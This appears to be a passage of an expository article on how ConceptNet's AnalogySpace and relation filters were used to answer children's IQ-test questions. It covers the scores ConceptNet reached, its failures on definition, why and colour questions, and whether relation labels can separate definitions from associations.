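Smoothing raises the scores of features that similar concepts share, but a definition also needs a feature that sets the concept apart. In the toy matrix, "IsA dwelling" sets "house" apart, but smoothing moves it to the bottom of the list.

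A relation filter can remove only some of these errors. AnalogySpace keeps the relation as part of each feature, so a filter that admits only IsA would remove windows and doors and return "dwelling" for "house". It would also return "dwelling" for "school", because that false feature is an IsA feature too, and the filter works on scores that smoothing has already changed.

### Does smoothing explain the windows?

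Smoothing could plausibly explain the answer "Houses usually have windows", but nobody has shown that it does. Ohlsson and colleagues reported the answer without identifying its cause, and "HasA window" might already have had a high confidence score before smoothing. To find out, someone would have to compare how the features in the row for "house" rank before and after the SVD.

The toy example also exaggerates the effect. With a single pattern, features rank in the same order for every concept, so "house" and "train" cannot have different best answers. As k grows, Aₖ gets closer to the original matrix and the smoothing weakens. Two patterns reproduce the toy matrix exactly, which puts "IsA dwelling" back in first place with a score of 2. The IQ test used k = 500, ten times as many patterns as the 2008 survey, so its smoothing was much milder than in the toy example, though 500 is still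 small compared with 22,000 concepts.

Normalising columns may weaken the effect further. A feature that thousands of things share usually has a longer column than a rare one, so dividing each column by its length reduces the common feature's relative weight. The toy features keep the same relative weights because all three columns have length 2.

Still, some indirect evidence supports the explanation. ConceptNet did well on another part of the IQ test, which asked what two things have in common. Ohlsson and colleagues suggest that this may be because AnalogySpace's designers wanted it to abstract categories. A preference for shared features is useful for saying how a pen resembles a pencil, but much less useful for saying what a pen is.

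Recommender systems offer a closer mathematical parallel. Many of them reduce a matrix in a similar way, with users in place of concepts and films or products in place of features, so a popular film is like a feature that many concepts share. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) finds that the strongest pattern mostly reflects how popular each item is, and that keeping fewer dimensions gives this pattern more influence over the rankings. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) also finds that popularity is the main axis along which items differ.

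*Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) also found in experiments that low-dimensional models recommended many popular items. On one dataset, the setting with the least popularity bias did not give the best rankings, so a value of k that suits one purpose can be wrong for another. None of this research tested ConceptNet. Popularity is also less of a fault in a film recommendation than in a definition, because people often enjoy popular films.

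*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) applies SVD to data about items and their features, and finds that deep linear networks learn the patterns with the largest singular values first. When the items form a hierarchy, the networks learn broad divisions before finer ones. A truncated SVD also keeps the patterns with the largest singular values, so one with a small k might separate buildings from animals but still confuse houses with barns.

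AnalogySpace's designers wanted rough conclusions from noisy and subjective data, and were more interested in tendencies, connotations and analogies than in whether a statement was strictly true. They could fairly say that they never set out to write a dictionary. In *Digital Intuition*, Havasi, Pustejovsky and colleagues (2009) describe similar aims: to reveal large-scale patterns, smooth over noise and predict new knowledge.

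AnalogySpace also starts from better data than latent semantic analysis, the document-search technique it borrows from. Latent semantic analysis applies SVD to counts of which words occur in which documents, so it can link "house" and "window" only because they appear in the same texts. AnalogySpace starts from assertions that people made, each with a stated relation, so its link between the two is a fact about houses. If smoothing caused the answer, it ranked a meaningful fact too high, which is a different problem from the biases of written text.

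### Word vectors without relations

Later versions of ConceptNet dropped the feature columns. For version 5.5, Speer and colleagues built a matrix with words and phrases as both rows and columns. Each cell contains the total weight of all edges between two terms, whatever their relations. If the three edges between "house" and "windows" in ConceptNet 5.8 each had a weight of 1, the cell would contain 3, with no record of which edges or relations made up the total.

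The next step compares each total with the total expected from how well connected the two terms are overall, and sets negative results to zero. This measure is called positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI). A truncated SVD then reduces each term to a word vector of 300 numbers, and the resulting set of vectors is called ConceptNet-PPMI. Terms with similar connections end up with similar vectors.

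A second set of vectors, ConceptNet Numberbatch, also uses vectors that the systems word2vec and GloVe learned from large amounts of text. A process called retrofitting moves each word's vector closer to those of its neighbours in ConceptNet while keeping it near its original position. This tends to pull all the vectors towards well-connected terms such as "person", which could also have dominated AnalogySpace. Speer and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average vector from each one.

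Numberbatch was very good at measuring how closely words are related. On a standard test of common words, its rankings had a correlation of 0.866 with human judgements. It also answered 56.1% of analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, correctly, while the average applicant gets about 57%. It did this without representing the relations between the words, and its makers thought that using ConceptNet's labels might improve the score.

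Words can be related without being similar, as "coffee" and "mug" are. "Window" and "building" are both closely related to "house". AnalogySpace would return them as "HasA window" and "IsA building", which a relation filter could separate. Word vectors give only a number for how close each word is to "house", so a relation filter cannot tell them apart.

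## Asking ConceptNet for definitions in a children's IQ test

The question "What is a house?" comes from a project at the University of Illinois at Chicago, where researchers gave ConceptNet 4 the verbal part of an IQ test for young children. For some of the test's questions, the child has to say what a word means. ConceptNet 4 has few assertions labelled as definitions, so the researchers tried to get definitions by accepting only answers with certain relations.

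The project led to three main papers. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2012), in *An Approach to Evaluate AI Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, tried the method on questions they had made up. A 2013 workshop paper, *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*, reported on the real test. The 2015 text is the fullest account, and Ohlsson and colleagues published the final version in a journal in 2017.

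### The test

Psychologists use the Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, third edition (WPPSI-III), to measure the IQ of children up to age seven and a quarter. A psychologist asks the verbal questions one-to-one, and the child answers freely instead of choosing from a list. Five subtests can count towards the verbal IQ.

| Subtest | What the child has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
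| Vocabulary | Explain what a word means | "What is a house?" |
| Information | Give a fact about an everyday thing | "Where can you find a penguin?" |
| Similarities | Say what two things have in common | "Pen and pencil are both ____" |
| Word Reasoning | Name a thing from one to three clues | "You can see through it" |
| Comprehension | Explain why people do something | "Why do people shake hands?" |

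The publisher keeps the real questions secret, so the researchers invented all the examples in their papers, including the one about the house. They used the real questions, under licence, to get the IQ scores. Only a licensed clinical psychologist or a university researcher in psychology may score the answers, so Ohlsson, a psychologist, scored them. A manual lists typical right and wrong answers to each question, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement.

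Ohlsson and colleagues chose this test because they expected parts of it to show the limits of current AI systems. The Vocabulary part is an odd fit for that purpose because, as they acknowledge, it would be very easy to write a program that looks up definitions in a dictionary. The Vocabulary score therefore measures how well a commonsense database can supply definitions, not how well computers in general can.

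The researchers also wanted to know how such a database would perform for ordinary computer scientists without help from its creators. They tried Cyc too, but it answered only a few of their practice questions, which they thought might reflect their own lack of training in Cyc rather than a flaw in the system. For ConceptNet, they wrote fewer than 500 lines of Python to cover all five subtests. They ranked the answers using AnalogySpace with k = 500, a value they chose by testing on their own questions. Values from 200 to 600 gave similar results.

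Each subtest has two scores. The strict score counts only the top answer, while the relaxed score counts the best of the top five. The relaxed score shows whether a good answer was near the top of the list, but ConceptNet could not have achieved that score alone, because a person had to pick out the good answer.

### From a word to a sentence

The 2012 paper describes how the Vocabulary program worked:

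1. It matches the word to a concept in ConceptNet.
2. It finds the concept's highest-scoring feature in AnalogySpace that uses one of eight permitted relations and has the word on the proper side of the relation.
3. It looks up the same pair of concepts in ConceptNet and takes the highest-scoring assertion that joins them. This assertion usually has the same relation as the feature, but it doesn't have to.
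4. It finds the highest-scoring "raw assertion" behind that assertion, which is a volunteer's entry after very light processing.
5. It turns the raw assertion back into an English sentence.

The second step contains the relation filter, which permits eight relations. The table lists them with the question ConceptNet 4 pairs with each. The counts come from Diochnos and cover English assertions with positive scores in the February 2010 database.

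| Permitted relation | Question | Assertions |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | What kind of thing is it? | 94,726 |
| HasProperty | What properties does it have? | 82,458 |
| UsedFor | What do you use it for? | 50,451 |
| CapableOf | What can it do? | 39,391 |
| HasA | (none) | 22,786 |
| Causes | What does it make happen? | 18,257 |
| MotivatedByGoal | Why would you do it? | 15,116 |
| DefinedAs | How do you define it? | 6,428 |

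These relations account for 329,613 of the 492,389 assertions with positive scores, or about two thirds. The largest relation the filter excludes is AtLocation, with 45,192 assertions. The filter also excludes PartOf, the generic links, and relations that describe the steps of an activity, such as HasSubevent and HasPrerequisite. It is therefore fairly loose, since apart from places and vague associations it keeps most of what volunteers wrote about everyday objects.

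The rule about sides may remove more features than the list of relations does, since every assertion gives AnalogySpace two features. For IsA, the word being defined has to come first, as in (dog, IsA, pet), which rules out features of "dog" such as "poodle IsA". The 2012 paper does not list the proper side for each of the other relations. If the word must always come first, the rule excludes half of all features, and the rule and the relation list together leave about a third.

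The last three steps are meant to turn a result such as "IsA pet" into an English sentence, but they can also change the answer. Suppose AnalogySpace picks windows as something a house has, while ConceptNet gives a higher score to the assertion that you find windows at a house. The third step would then switch to that assertion, even though AtLocation is not a permitted relation, because the program applies its filter before the switch and does not check the relation again.

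Printing the volunteer's original sentence could also hide a wrong label. The filter would admit the mistaken assertion (pen, IsA, write), but the program might then print the sensible sentence it came from.

In the 2015 text, Ohlsson and colleagues list the same eight relations for Vocabulary but do not mention the rule about sides or the last three steps, so it is unclear whether the program worked exactly the same way on the real test.

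### Dog, happy and the practice words

The team wrote 18 practice words for the Vocabulary subtest. Most name ordinary objects, such as "crayon", "airplane", "chair" and "shirt", but the list also includes "democracy", "truth", "running" and "between". "Between" must have been especially hard for this method, because it is not a kind of thing and has no parts or purpose.

For "dog", the best permitted feature linked the word to "pet". The program then found the assertion (dog, IsA, pet), followed it to a volunteer's entry, and produced "Dogs are a type of pet." The next two answers were that dogs can be friendly and that dogs can swim. The first answer does give a category, but cats are also pets, and a stray dog is not. The researchers were unsure whether it deserved one point or the full two. If all 18 words were worth two points, that decision would change the total by almost three percentage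 points.

"Animal" was not among the top three answers, which is surprising because "Dogs are a kind of animal" was the best-supported English assertion in ConceptNet 3. This counts slightly against the idea that AnalogySpace favours features that many things share, since there are more animals than pets. The idea could still hold if the concepts most similar to "dog", such as "cat", are mostly pets. The researchers mention that the system sometimes defined "dog" as a mammal instead, which is correct but more like a biologist's answer than a four-year-old's.

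The three answers for "happy" were "happy is when you feel good", "happy has joy" and "if you want to celebrate then you should be happy". The first is a good definition that a child might well give. The second is a loose association. The third is strange advice, and may have come from the MotivatedByGoal relation, with celebrating as the reason for being happy. All three passed the filter, so the program gave a good answer only because AnalogySpace happened to rank the definition first.

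With strict scoring, ConceptNet earned 50% of the available points on the practice words. Ohlsson and colleagues found this surprisingly low because Vocabulary seemed to need only retrieval and ConceptNet had earned 68% on Similarities. They suggested that they might have chosen difficult words and noted that Vocabulary answers were often hard to score.

Relaxed scoring raised every subtest to at least 75%. In nearly all the cases where it helped, the better answer ranked second or third. So for many of the practice words, ConceptNet contained a reasonable answer, but AnalogySpace ranked something else above it. A better filter might fix such mistakes if the wrong answer had a relation that the filter could exclude.

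The researchers warned that even these scores might be too high because the same team had written both the questions and the program that answered them. They also had no baseline for comparison, such as the score of a purely statistical method like latent semantic analysis.

### How did the windows get through?

The papers seem to differ on how the answer "Houses usually have windows" was produced. In the 2015 text, Ohlsson and colleagues explain that they introduced the filter because the top answers without it "were not always definitional", and they give the windows answer as their example, which suggests that it was produced without the filter. But the 2013 workshop paper reports the windows answer from a procedure that already had the filter. The 2012 paper also includes the filter and lists "house" among its words, but does not give the answer for it.

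The simplest explanation is that the filter did not affect this answer. The filter permits HasA, and "house" is on the correct side of "a house has windows". Because a filter only removes answers, "HasA window" would still have ranked first with the filter if it ranked first without it. Both papers would then be right about what happened, but the 2015 text would be using an answer that passes the filter to show why the filter is needed.

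The switch in the third step of the program is another possible explanation. Without a filter, the top feature might have linked houses and windows through AtLocation or another excluded relation. The program would then have looked for the best-supported assertion about the same two concepts. If this was the HasA assertion, it would have printed "Houses usually have windows." The filter would have removed that top feature, but "HasA window" might have ranked next and produced the same sentence. The 2012 paper confirms that the relation can change in this way. The 2015 wording, that the top answer "related houses to windows", is consistent with this explanation because it doesn't name the relation. But none of the papers reports such a switch for "house".

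The team also changed data during the project, moving from the February 2010 release of ConceptNet 4 to the March 2012 release, which had about 5% more concepts in AnalogySpace. The papers might be describing different runs, with a different top answer for "house" in each release. This is possible because the update greatly changed the score on another subtest, but the researchers do not connect the update with the answers for "house".

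The first explanation fits the papers best, since it relies only on the published list of relations. Whichever explanation is right, a filter that permitted HasA could not reliably remove the answer about windows. The program might have rejected that answer because of the word "usually", but the researchers did not use ConceptNet's frequency marking. None of the papers reports a better answer for "house" from the filter.

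### Results on the real test

An IQ test compares a child's answers with those of other children of the same age. For each subtest, the scorer adds up the points and converts the total into a scaled score from 1 to 19. The average for each age is 10, and the standard deviation is 3. ConceptNet has no such age, so the researchers had to choose one. The table shows its results when they treated it as a child of exactly four.

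| Subtest | Points, strict | Points, relaxed | Scaled score, strict | Scaled score, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 20 | 21 | 13 | 14 |
| Similarities | 24 | 37 | 13 | 19 |
| Information | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Word Reasoning | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Comprehension | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

ConceptNet's Vocabulary score of 13 is one standard deviation above average for a four-year-old. This score and the 50% on the practice words measure different things. A four-year-old can miss many of the points and still do better than most others of the same age.

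Relaxed scoring added only one point to the Vocabulary total, although it had made a large difference on the practice words. The papers do not explain why. Lower-ranked answers may have earned less credit under the official manual than under the researchers' scoring of their own questions, or the system may have handled the real test words differently.

The relaxed score takes the best of the top five answers, so this small gain means that reordering those five could have added at most one point. A stricter filter, such as one without HasA, could have added more only by moving good answers up from below fifth place.

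The Similarities results show how sensitive the top answer was to changes in the data. For each of the two words, the program collected up to 100 features of the word and of each of its two closest neighbours. It then returned the highest-scoring feature that both sets shared. With the 2010 release, ConceptNet's strict scaled score was 19, the highest possible, for a four-year-old, and 11, still above average, for a seven-year-old. With the 2012 release, a minor update, the strict score for a four-year-old fell by two standard deviations to 13, although the relaxed score rose. The good answers were still in the top five, but less often in first place.

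The verbal IQ combines three of the five subtests, normally Information, Word Reasoning and Vocabulary. ConceptNet's strict scaled scores on these at age four add up to 30, the total for three average scores, which gave it a verbal IQ of 100. The same answers gave it an IQ of 88 when the researchers scored it as a five-year-old, and 72 as a seven-year-old, because older children do better on the test.

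The test's rules allow other combinations of subtests, so ConceptNet's rank among four-year-olds depended on which ones the researchers counted. It ranked at the 79th percentile with its three best subtests and at the 21st with its three worst. Compared with seven-year-olds, it was below the 10th percentile with every combination they tried.

### Why this is not a four-year-old's verbal ability

In their 2015 abstract, Ohlsson and colleagues warn that the results do not show that ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. They present the test as an objective way to compare AI systems and find their weak points. The university had earlier announced the study in UIC Today under a bolder headline, *Computer smart as a 4-year-old*, and the workshop paper had a similar title.

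One reason for the warning is that the scores were so uneven. ConceptNet was above average at defining words but well below average at explaining why people do things, the subtest most closely associated with common sense. Sloan told UIC Today that in a child, such large differences between subtests might be a sign that something was wrong.

ConceptNet's mistakes were also unlike a child's. In one practice question for Word Reasoning, the clues were that the animal has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa, and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's top five answers were "dog", "farm", "creature", "home" and "cat". A child who did not know about lions might guess "tiger", but probably wouldn't guess "farm" after hearing that the answer was an animal. Both guesses would count as equally wrong in an IQ score.

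Programs also reach their scores in ways that children do not. In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues survey about thirty programs that took intelligence tests and count this study among the few that tried verbal ones. They criticise the "big switch" approach, in which a small program sends each type of problem to a specialised solver. Such a system can do well on a broad test without broad ability. The system used in the ConceptNet study partly fits this description. All five subtests drew on the same general database, but the researchers wrote separate routines for different kinds of question, and the eight-relation filter was part of the one for Vocabulary. The researchers decided in advance that "What is a house?" calls for a definition, whereas a child has to work this out from the question alone.

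### The missing score without the filter

The researchers never published a Vocabulary score without the filter. The 50% on the practice words and the scaled score of 13 on the real test were both obtained with it, so neither shows how much the filter helped. The filter may also have raised the standard verbal IQ, a third of which comes from Vocabulary, but we can't tell from the published figures.

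The relation filter might have helped a great deal, because without it "What is a dog?" could have returned places where people find dogs or a list of breeds. It might also have changed very little. About two thirds of ConceptNet's positively scored assertions use a permitted relation, and an unfiltered top answer with one of these relations on the proper side would have stayed on top. The filter could even have removed some good answers. For example, being part of a hand is a large part of what "finger" means, but PartOf is not a permitted relation.

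The team could have measured the filter's effect by running the 18 practice words with and without it and having someone score the answers without knowing which run they came from. A third run with only the rule about sides would have separated that rule's effect from the relation list's.

They did report a comparison for another choice, whether to drop single words from a question when ConceptNet also recognised a phrase containing them, such as "shake" and "hand" in "shake hand". Dropping them considerably improved the answers to their practice Comprehension questions but somewhat worsened those to their practice Information questions. The harm was unexpected, because the change had seemed like an obvious improvement.

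## Filters for why, where and what-colour questions

The Vocabulary program permitted the same eight relations for every word. For the Information and Comprehension subtests, Ohlsson and colleagues chose the permitted relations based on the wording of each question. A filter like this can ensure that a "where" question gets a location, but not that the location is correct.

### Matching relations to words

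The program looked at how a question began and searched it for a few telling phrases.

| Wording of the question | Permitted relations |
|---|---|
| Begins with "why" | Causes, CausesDesire, Desires, HasPrerequisite, HasSubevent, MotivatedByGoal, UsedFor |
| Begins with "where" | AtLocation, LocatedNear |
| Begins with "what" | Thirteen relations, which the researchers do not name |
| Contains "use" or "used" | UsedFor |
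| Contains "made of", "make from" or "made out of" | MadeOf |

The program then removed the matching words from the question because they could distort the search. The researchers learned this from the question "What is made out of wood?", in which ConceptNet's language tools found the concept "make out", and the answer was about a couple making out. When the program searched only for "wood" and required the MadeOf relation, the top answer was "paper MadeOf", meaning that paper is made of wood.

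Ohlsson and colleagues call this good luck. "MadeOf tree", meaning that wood comes from trees, uses the same relation but answers a different question. The program did not work out which side of the relation "wood" should be on, so it would have accepted either.

The filter for "what" was much looser than the one for "where", allowing thirteen relations instead of two. In the 2012 pilot, Ohlsson and colleagues asked "What is inside of tires?" and got "Sleep MotivatedByGoal tires". The software may have confused car tyres with being tired, which would explain the link to sleep. MotivatedByGoal is an odd relation to allow for a question about what is inside something, but "what" can introduce almost any kind of question.

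### From sunscreen to a box

The researchers show each step for the question "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?":

1. The program checks whether the question is about a colour or a number, which it is not.
2. It finds "why" at the start and selects the seven relations for "why" questions.
3. It removes the opening words, which leaves "put on sunscreen in summer".
4. ConceptNet's language tools find four concepts in this phrase: "put", "sunscreen", "put sunscreen" and "summer".
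5. The program drops "put" and "sunscreen" because "put sunscreen" already contains them.
6. AnalogySpace adds the rows for "put sunscreen" and "summer" and ranks the features by their total scores.
7. The program returns the highest-ranked feature that has one of the seven relations, which is "UsedFor box".

Ohlsson and colleagues read this as "Sunscreen UsedFor Box" and call it "dreadful". But they print the feature with the label "Left", so it might instead mean that a box is used for something. Speer and colleagues write that the software labels the feature in "a pig has legs" as "right" because "leg" comes after the relation. By that convention, "Left" would put "box" before UsedFor. Both readings pass the filter, though neither explains why people wear sunscreen.

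The filter worked here because UsedFor is a sensible relation for a "why" question. "Why do we have refrigerators in our kitchens?" got the answer "UsedFor store food", which is very good. "Why do we shower?" got "Causes become clean". But the program always returns the best permitted feature, even if none is good.

An answer can also be true without fully answering the question. For "Why is it bad to put a knife in your mouth?", the program returned "UsedFor cut". Knives are for cutting, which is part of the reason, but the answer leaves out that the knife might cut your mouth. The researchers scored it as wrong.

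The "where" questions had similar problems. "Where can you find a penguin?" correctly got "AtLocation zoo", but "Where does your food go when you swallow it?" got "AtLocation refrigerator". Food is often in a refrigerator, so the fact is true and has the right relation, but it doesn't answer a question about swallowing. In the 2012 pilot, the same question produced "refrigeration" first and "stomach" lower down. A location filter would not help choose between a refrigerator and a stomach, because food can be in either.

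### Did ConceptNet know about sunscreen?

Berger-Wolf, Diochnos and colleagues returned to the sunscreen question in *Commonsense knowledge bases and network analysis* (2013). They report that AnalogySpace's answers had included "UsedFor cook" and "Causes strike match", presumably in a different run from the one that returned the box. They wanted to know whether ConceptNet lacked the facts for a better answer or the program had failed to find them.

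They used spreading activation, a search method that starts at several concepts and passes a signal from each to its neighbours, round by round. Concepts reached from more than one starting point may help connect those starting points. Starting from "put sunscreen" and "summer", the first phase reached 6,700 concepts. Signals from both starting points met at "heat", "hot" and "fall".

One path linked "put sunscreen" to "summer" through "go swim" and "heat". ConceptNet contained the assertions that heat makes people want to go swimming (CausesDesire) and that going swimming requires putting on sunscreen (HasPrerequisite). They give a partial explanation that leaves out sunburn, and Berger-Wolf and colleagues call this explanation only a slightly better justification.

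Both relations are on the list for "why" questions, so the filter would have accepted either fact. But the program returns only one feature, and this explanation needs two assertions in the right order.

The same experiment also gives some evidence for filtering. The assertion about swimming and sunscreen ranked 30th overall after the second round, but it was in the top two among assertions with the relation HasPrerequisite. A filter for that relation would have brought it close to the top, although someone would first have to know which relation to look for.

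Ambiguous words probably caused some of the wrong answers. Summer is a season, but ConceptNet also linked "season" to cooking a meal, in the sense of adding salt and spices. Berger-Wolf and colleagues think this explains the unexpected appearance of "cook". Similarly, ConceptNet linked "fall" to both autumn and climbing.

### Why every colour was blue

The researchers' first colour question was "What color is the sky?" The program returned "IsA blue", so they saw no need for special treatment. They later found that it answered "blue" to almost all "what color" questions, including "What color is snow?"

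Their explanation is that AnalogySpace associated "blue" with the concept "color" more strongly than it did other colours, such as "white". The program adds the scores for all the concepts in a question, so this could outweigh the link between "snow" and "white". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "color" contributes 5 points to blue and 2 to white, while "snow" contributes 2 to white and none to blue. Blue then scores 5 and white scores 4. "Color" would contribute the same points in every question that included it, so blue would win unless the other concepts strongly favoured another colour.

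Ohlsson and colleagues removed "color" from the query, which leaves white ahead by 2 points to 0 in the made-up example. But without that word, the program could just as easily answer "cold" or "winter", because snow is also cold and falls in winter. They therefore also required the answer to be a colour.

To check that an answer was a colour, the program looked up how strongly ConceptNet supported the assertion that the answer IsA color. The researchers tested black, white and the seven colours of the rainbow, and indigo had the lowest score. They set the threshold at 95% of that score, so that a word could score slightly lower than indigo and still pass. They treated "how many" questions the same way, using numbers in place of colours.

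This second check filters by category. A relation filter tests how snow is connected to the proposed answer, but "snow is white" and "snow is cold" can both have the relation HasProperty. The colour check uses a different assertion, about whether the answer itself is a colour. It can reject "cold", but it would accept both "blue" and "white", so choosing the right colour still depends on the ranking.

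The category scores also contained mistakes. Eight words, including "person", "yourself", "organ" and "much", scored surprisingly high as a colour or a number, so the researchers excluded them by hand. Smoothing may have caused these errors, since it can give a concept a category that belongs to its neighbours.

More recent systems also filter answers by category. *Deliberation on Priors* (2025) has a language model read a question and list conditions the answer should meet, such as being a country. This replaces hand-written rules for phrases like "what color".

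*Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (Kitzelmann, 2026) compares the effects of category and relation checks in Hetionet, a database of biomedical facts. When the question is which compounds treat a given disease, the category check rejects anything that is not a compound. The relation check looks for a "treats" link between the compound and that disease. Because the database may be incomplete, a missing link does not count against an answer, so this check cannot remove anything.

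The category check raised the share of correct answers from 66% to 70%, and the relation check helped rank the remaining answers. Correct answers satisfied all of the category and relation conditions, while wrong ones satisfied 42% of them on average. Kitzelmann built the candidate lists by adding wrong answers to correct ones, so the size of these effects depends partly on which wrong answers were added.

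Kitzelmann's relation check also requires more evidence than the ConceptNet filters do, because it looks for a stored fact that connects the answer to the thing in the question. The ConceptNet filter passed "UsedFor box" because the label "UsedFor" was on its list, whether or not anyone had entered a fact about sunscreen and boxes.

### Which concepts go into the query

The answers also depended on how the program divided a question into concepts. For "Why do people shake hands?", the language tools returned "shake", "hand" and "shake hand". With all three in the query, the top answer was "epileptic fit". With "shake hand" alone, the answers were much better: "thank", "flirt" and "meet friend".

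All four answers had the relation HasSubevent, so the filter treated them alike. The improvement came from removing "shake", which on its own means something different from "shake hands". Shaking is part of an epileptic fit, while shaking hands is part of meeting a friend.

In the 2012 pilot, the top three answers to this question were to hold, to grasp and to grab. The fourth was that playing the harp is a prerequisite for shaking hands, and the fifth was that tying one's shoelaces is. None of the five mentioned friendship, greeting or respect.

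Removing the single words from the query had the opposite effect on "Where can you find a teacher?" The top answers were "school" and "classroom" when the query contained "find teacher", "find" and "teacher", but "band" and "piano" when it contained only "find teacher", perhaps because people who talk about finding a teacher often want music lessons. All four answers again had the relation AtLocation.

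"Shake hands" is a phrase with its own meaning, whereas "find" is part of how people ask where something is. A rule that removed "find" along with "where" might have worked for both questions, but the researchers did not report trying one. Before running the real test, they decided to remove the single words because this gave better results overall on their practice questions. On the real questions, it helped somewhat with Comprehension and made no significant difference to Information.

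### The lion riddle

Word Reasoning gives clues instead of a question, so the program had no opening word to use for choosing relations. It turned the clues into concepts, added any new clues to the earlier ones, and searched for the best match. The researchers removed twelve common concepts that had proved unhelpful, including "person", "get" and "not". Removing "not" is risky, because a clue such as "it does not bark" could then count as evidence for a dog.

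In the lion riddle, the program ranked "dog" first, "farm" second and "home" fourth, although one clue was that the animal is a cat. Ohlsson and colleagues point out that common sense should at least limit the answers to animals, and then to kinds of cat after that clue.

The program already made this sort of check for colours. If it had required each answer to be an animal, it could have rejected "farm" and "home", but "dog" would still have come first. Requiring a kind of cat could have removed "dog" too. But the program would have had to work out that category from the clues, whereas the answer to a "what color" question is always a colour.

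### Low scores on two subtests

On the real test, ConceptNet's strict scaled scores for a four-year-old were 10 (average) for Information but only 7 for both Word Reasoning and Comprehension.

Relaxed scoring did not raise the two low scores, so the second to fifth answers never scored higher than the first. On the practice questions, it had raised the Comprehension score from 42% to 75%.

The test's stopping rules may have lowered some scores. A subtest can end after, for example, five zeros in a row, on the assumption that the remaining questions will be too hard. That assumption is reasonable for a child, but the questions ConceptNet got wrong were not consistently the ones children find hard, so it might have answered some later questions correctly.

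Ohlsson and colleagues blame part of the problem on the language tools. The question "What is a saw used for?" got the answer "An eye is used to see" because the software had changed "saw" to "see". The answer is true and has the UsedFor relation that the filter required, but it is about the wrong word. The knowledge base recorded that "eye" comes before UsedFor and "see" after it, but the tools that processed the question ignored this order.

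Some facts were missing, such as the freezing point of water in Fahrenheit. Others were in the full database but not in the smaller part that AnalogySpace used. Sloan also blamed a lack of implicit facts, which are so obvious that people do not realise they know them. The example in UIC's 2013 news article *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old* is that a computer may store the temperature at which water freezes, while people know that ice is cold.

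But more facts would not be enough for "why" questions, which made up most of the Comprehension subtest. The researchers thought the program also needed special routines for building explanations and combining clues. The facts about heat, swimming and sunscreen support this view, because ConceptNet already contained them but the program had no way to combine them.

"Why" questions remained difficult for later systems that learned from text. *TellMeWhy* (Lal and Mooney, 2021) presented more than 30,000 questions about why characters in short stories do things. The best systems tested were far worse than people, especially on questions whose answers were not in the story, which made up a third of the total. *Using Commonsense Knowledge to Answer Why-Questions* (Lal, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on the same questions, with added facts from COMET, a model that generates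 commonsense statements. The largest models did substantially better.

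## Do the permitted relations pick out definitions?

The filter for the Vocabulary subtest was based on the assumption that definitions tend to use certain relations. But "a dog is an animal" and "a dog is a pet" both use IsA, and only the first is true of every dog. The other seven permitted relations also cover both kinds of statement.

### The eight relations one by one

For each relation, the table gives one example that helps to define a word and one that doesn't. The descriptions are shortened from *Relations*, a 2019 documentation page for ConceptNet 5. The triangle, bachelor, airplane and newspaper examples are invented, and the rest come from ConceptNet or its documentation.

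| Relation | What (A, relation, B) means | Helps to define A | Does not define A |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsA | Every A is a B | A dog is an animal | A dog is a pet |
| HasA | B belongs to A | A triangle has three sides | A house has windows |
| HasProperty | B describes A | A bachelor is unmarried | Houses are old |
| UsedFor | The purpose of A is B | An airplane is used to travel | A newspaper is used to swat flies |
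| CapableOf | A can typically do B | A knife can cut | Houses can burn |
| DefinedAs | B explains what A means | Peace is the absence of war | A religious tract is the GPL |
| MotivatedByGoal | Someone does A to get B | People compete to win | People bake a cake because it is their child's birthday |
| Causes | A typically causes B | Buying a house leads to owning a house | Buying a house leads to debt |

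"A dog is a pet" breaks the documentation's rule for IsA, because strays are dogs but not pets. A dog can also stop being a pet, for instance if its owner abandons it, but it cannot stop being an animal. Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty, who developed a method for checking category hierarchies around 2000, call categories like "animal" rigid, because their members cannot leave them without ceasing to exist. ConceptNet uses IsA both for rigid categories and for roles like "pet". It also uses IsA for different senses of a word, so its *dog (n)* page lists a dog as a type of canine, domestic animal and "chap", presumably as in "you lucky dog".

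The difficulty with UsedFor is that a thing's purpose can differ from its uses, but the documentation treats the two as the same. People use newspapers to kill flies, for example, but publishers don't print them for that. ConceptNet's *Edge list* gives "pretending you have a real car" as a use of a toy car, which explains fairly well what a toy car is, but it also gives "keeping houses from being built nearby" as a use of farmland. The uses on ConceptNet's *apartment house* page include "many family groups to live in" and also "storing things in", which is true of almost any building.

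HasProperty can link a word to opposites. ConceptNet lists both "old" and "new" as properties of houses, and they can't both be part of the word's meaning. CapableOf and Causes describe what typically happens, so their official meanings allow for exceptions. ConceptNet's *buying house* page lists both "debt" and "owning a house" as effects, and the relation label doesn't help to choose between them for a definition.

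Even DefinedAs, which should be the safest of the eight permitted relations, links "one instance of a religious tract" to the GPL, a software licence, in ConceptNet's *Edge list*. This was probably a volunteer's joke.

A relation label therefore can't separate definitions from associations. Filtering by relation may still help, since an IsA assertion is probably more likely to help define a word than an AtLocation assertion. To measure how much it helps, someone would have to sample assertions at random from each relation and ask people which ones help define the word. Ohlsson and colleagues instead chose their eight relations by judgement.

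The excluded relations can also define things. "A snowman is made of snow" is a large part of what "snowman" means, but MadeOf is not on the list. MadeOf is no more reliable than the permitted relations, though, since ConceptNet also lists houses as made of wood, and a house need not be made of wood.

### Defining and characteristic features

If the relation label doesn't make a feature definitional, something else must. Aristotle held that a definition gives a kind and a distinguishing mark, as in "a triangle is a polygon with three sides", but he thought that not every distinguishing mark was enough. For example, he held that all humans, and only humans, can learn grammar, but that this doesn't state what a human is.

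Smith, Shoben and Rips (1974) based a psychological theory on a similar distinction in *Structure and Process in Semantic Memory*. They proposed that people store a word's meaning as a set of features, some more defining and others merely characteristic. Having wings is one of the more defining features of a robin, while perching in trees is characteristic. Characteristic features are much the same as what earlier sections called typical features.

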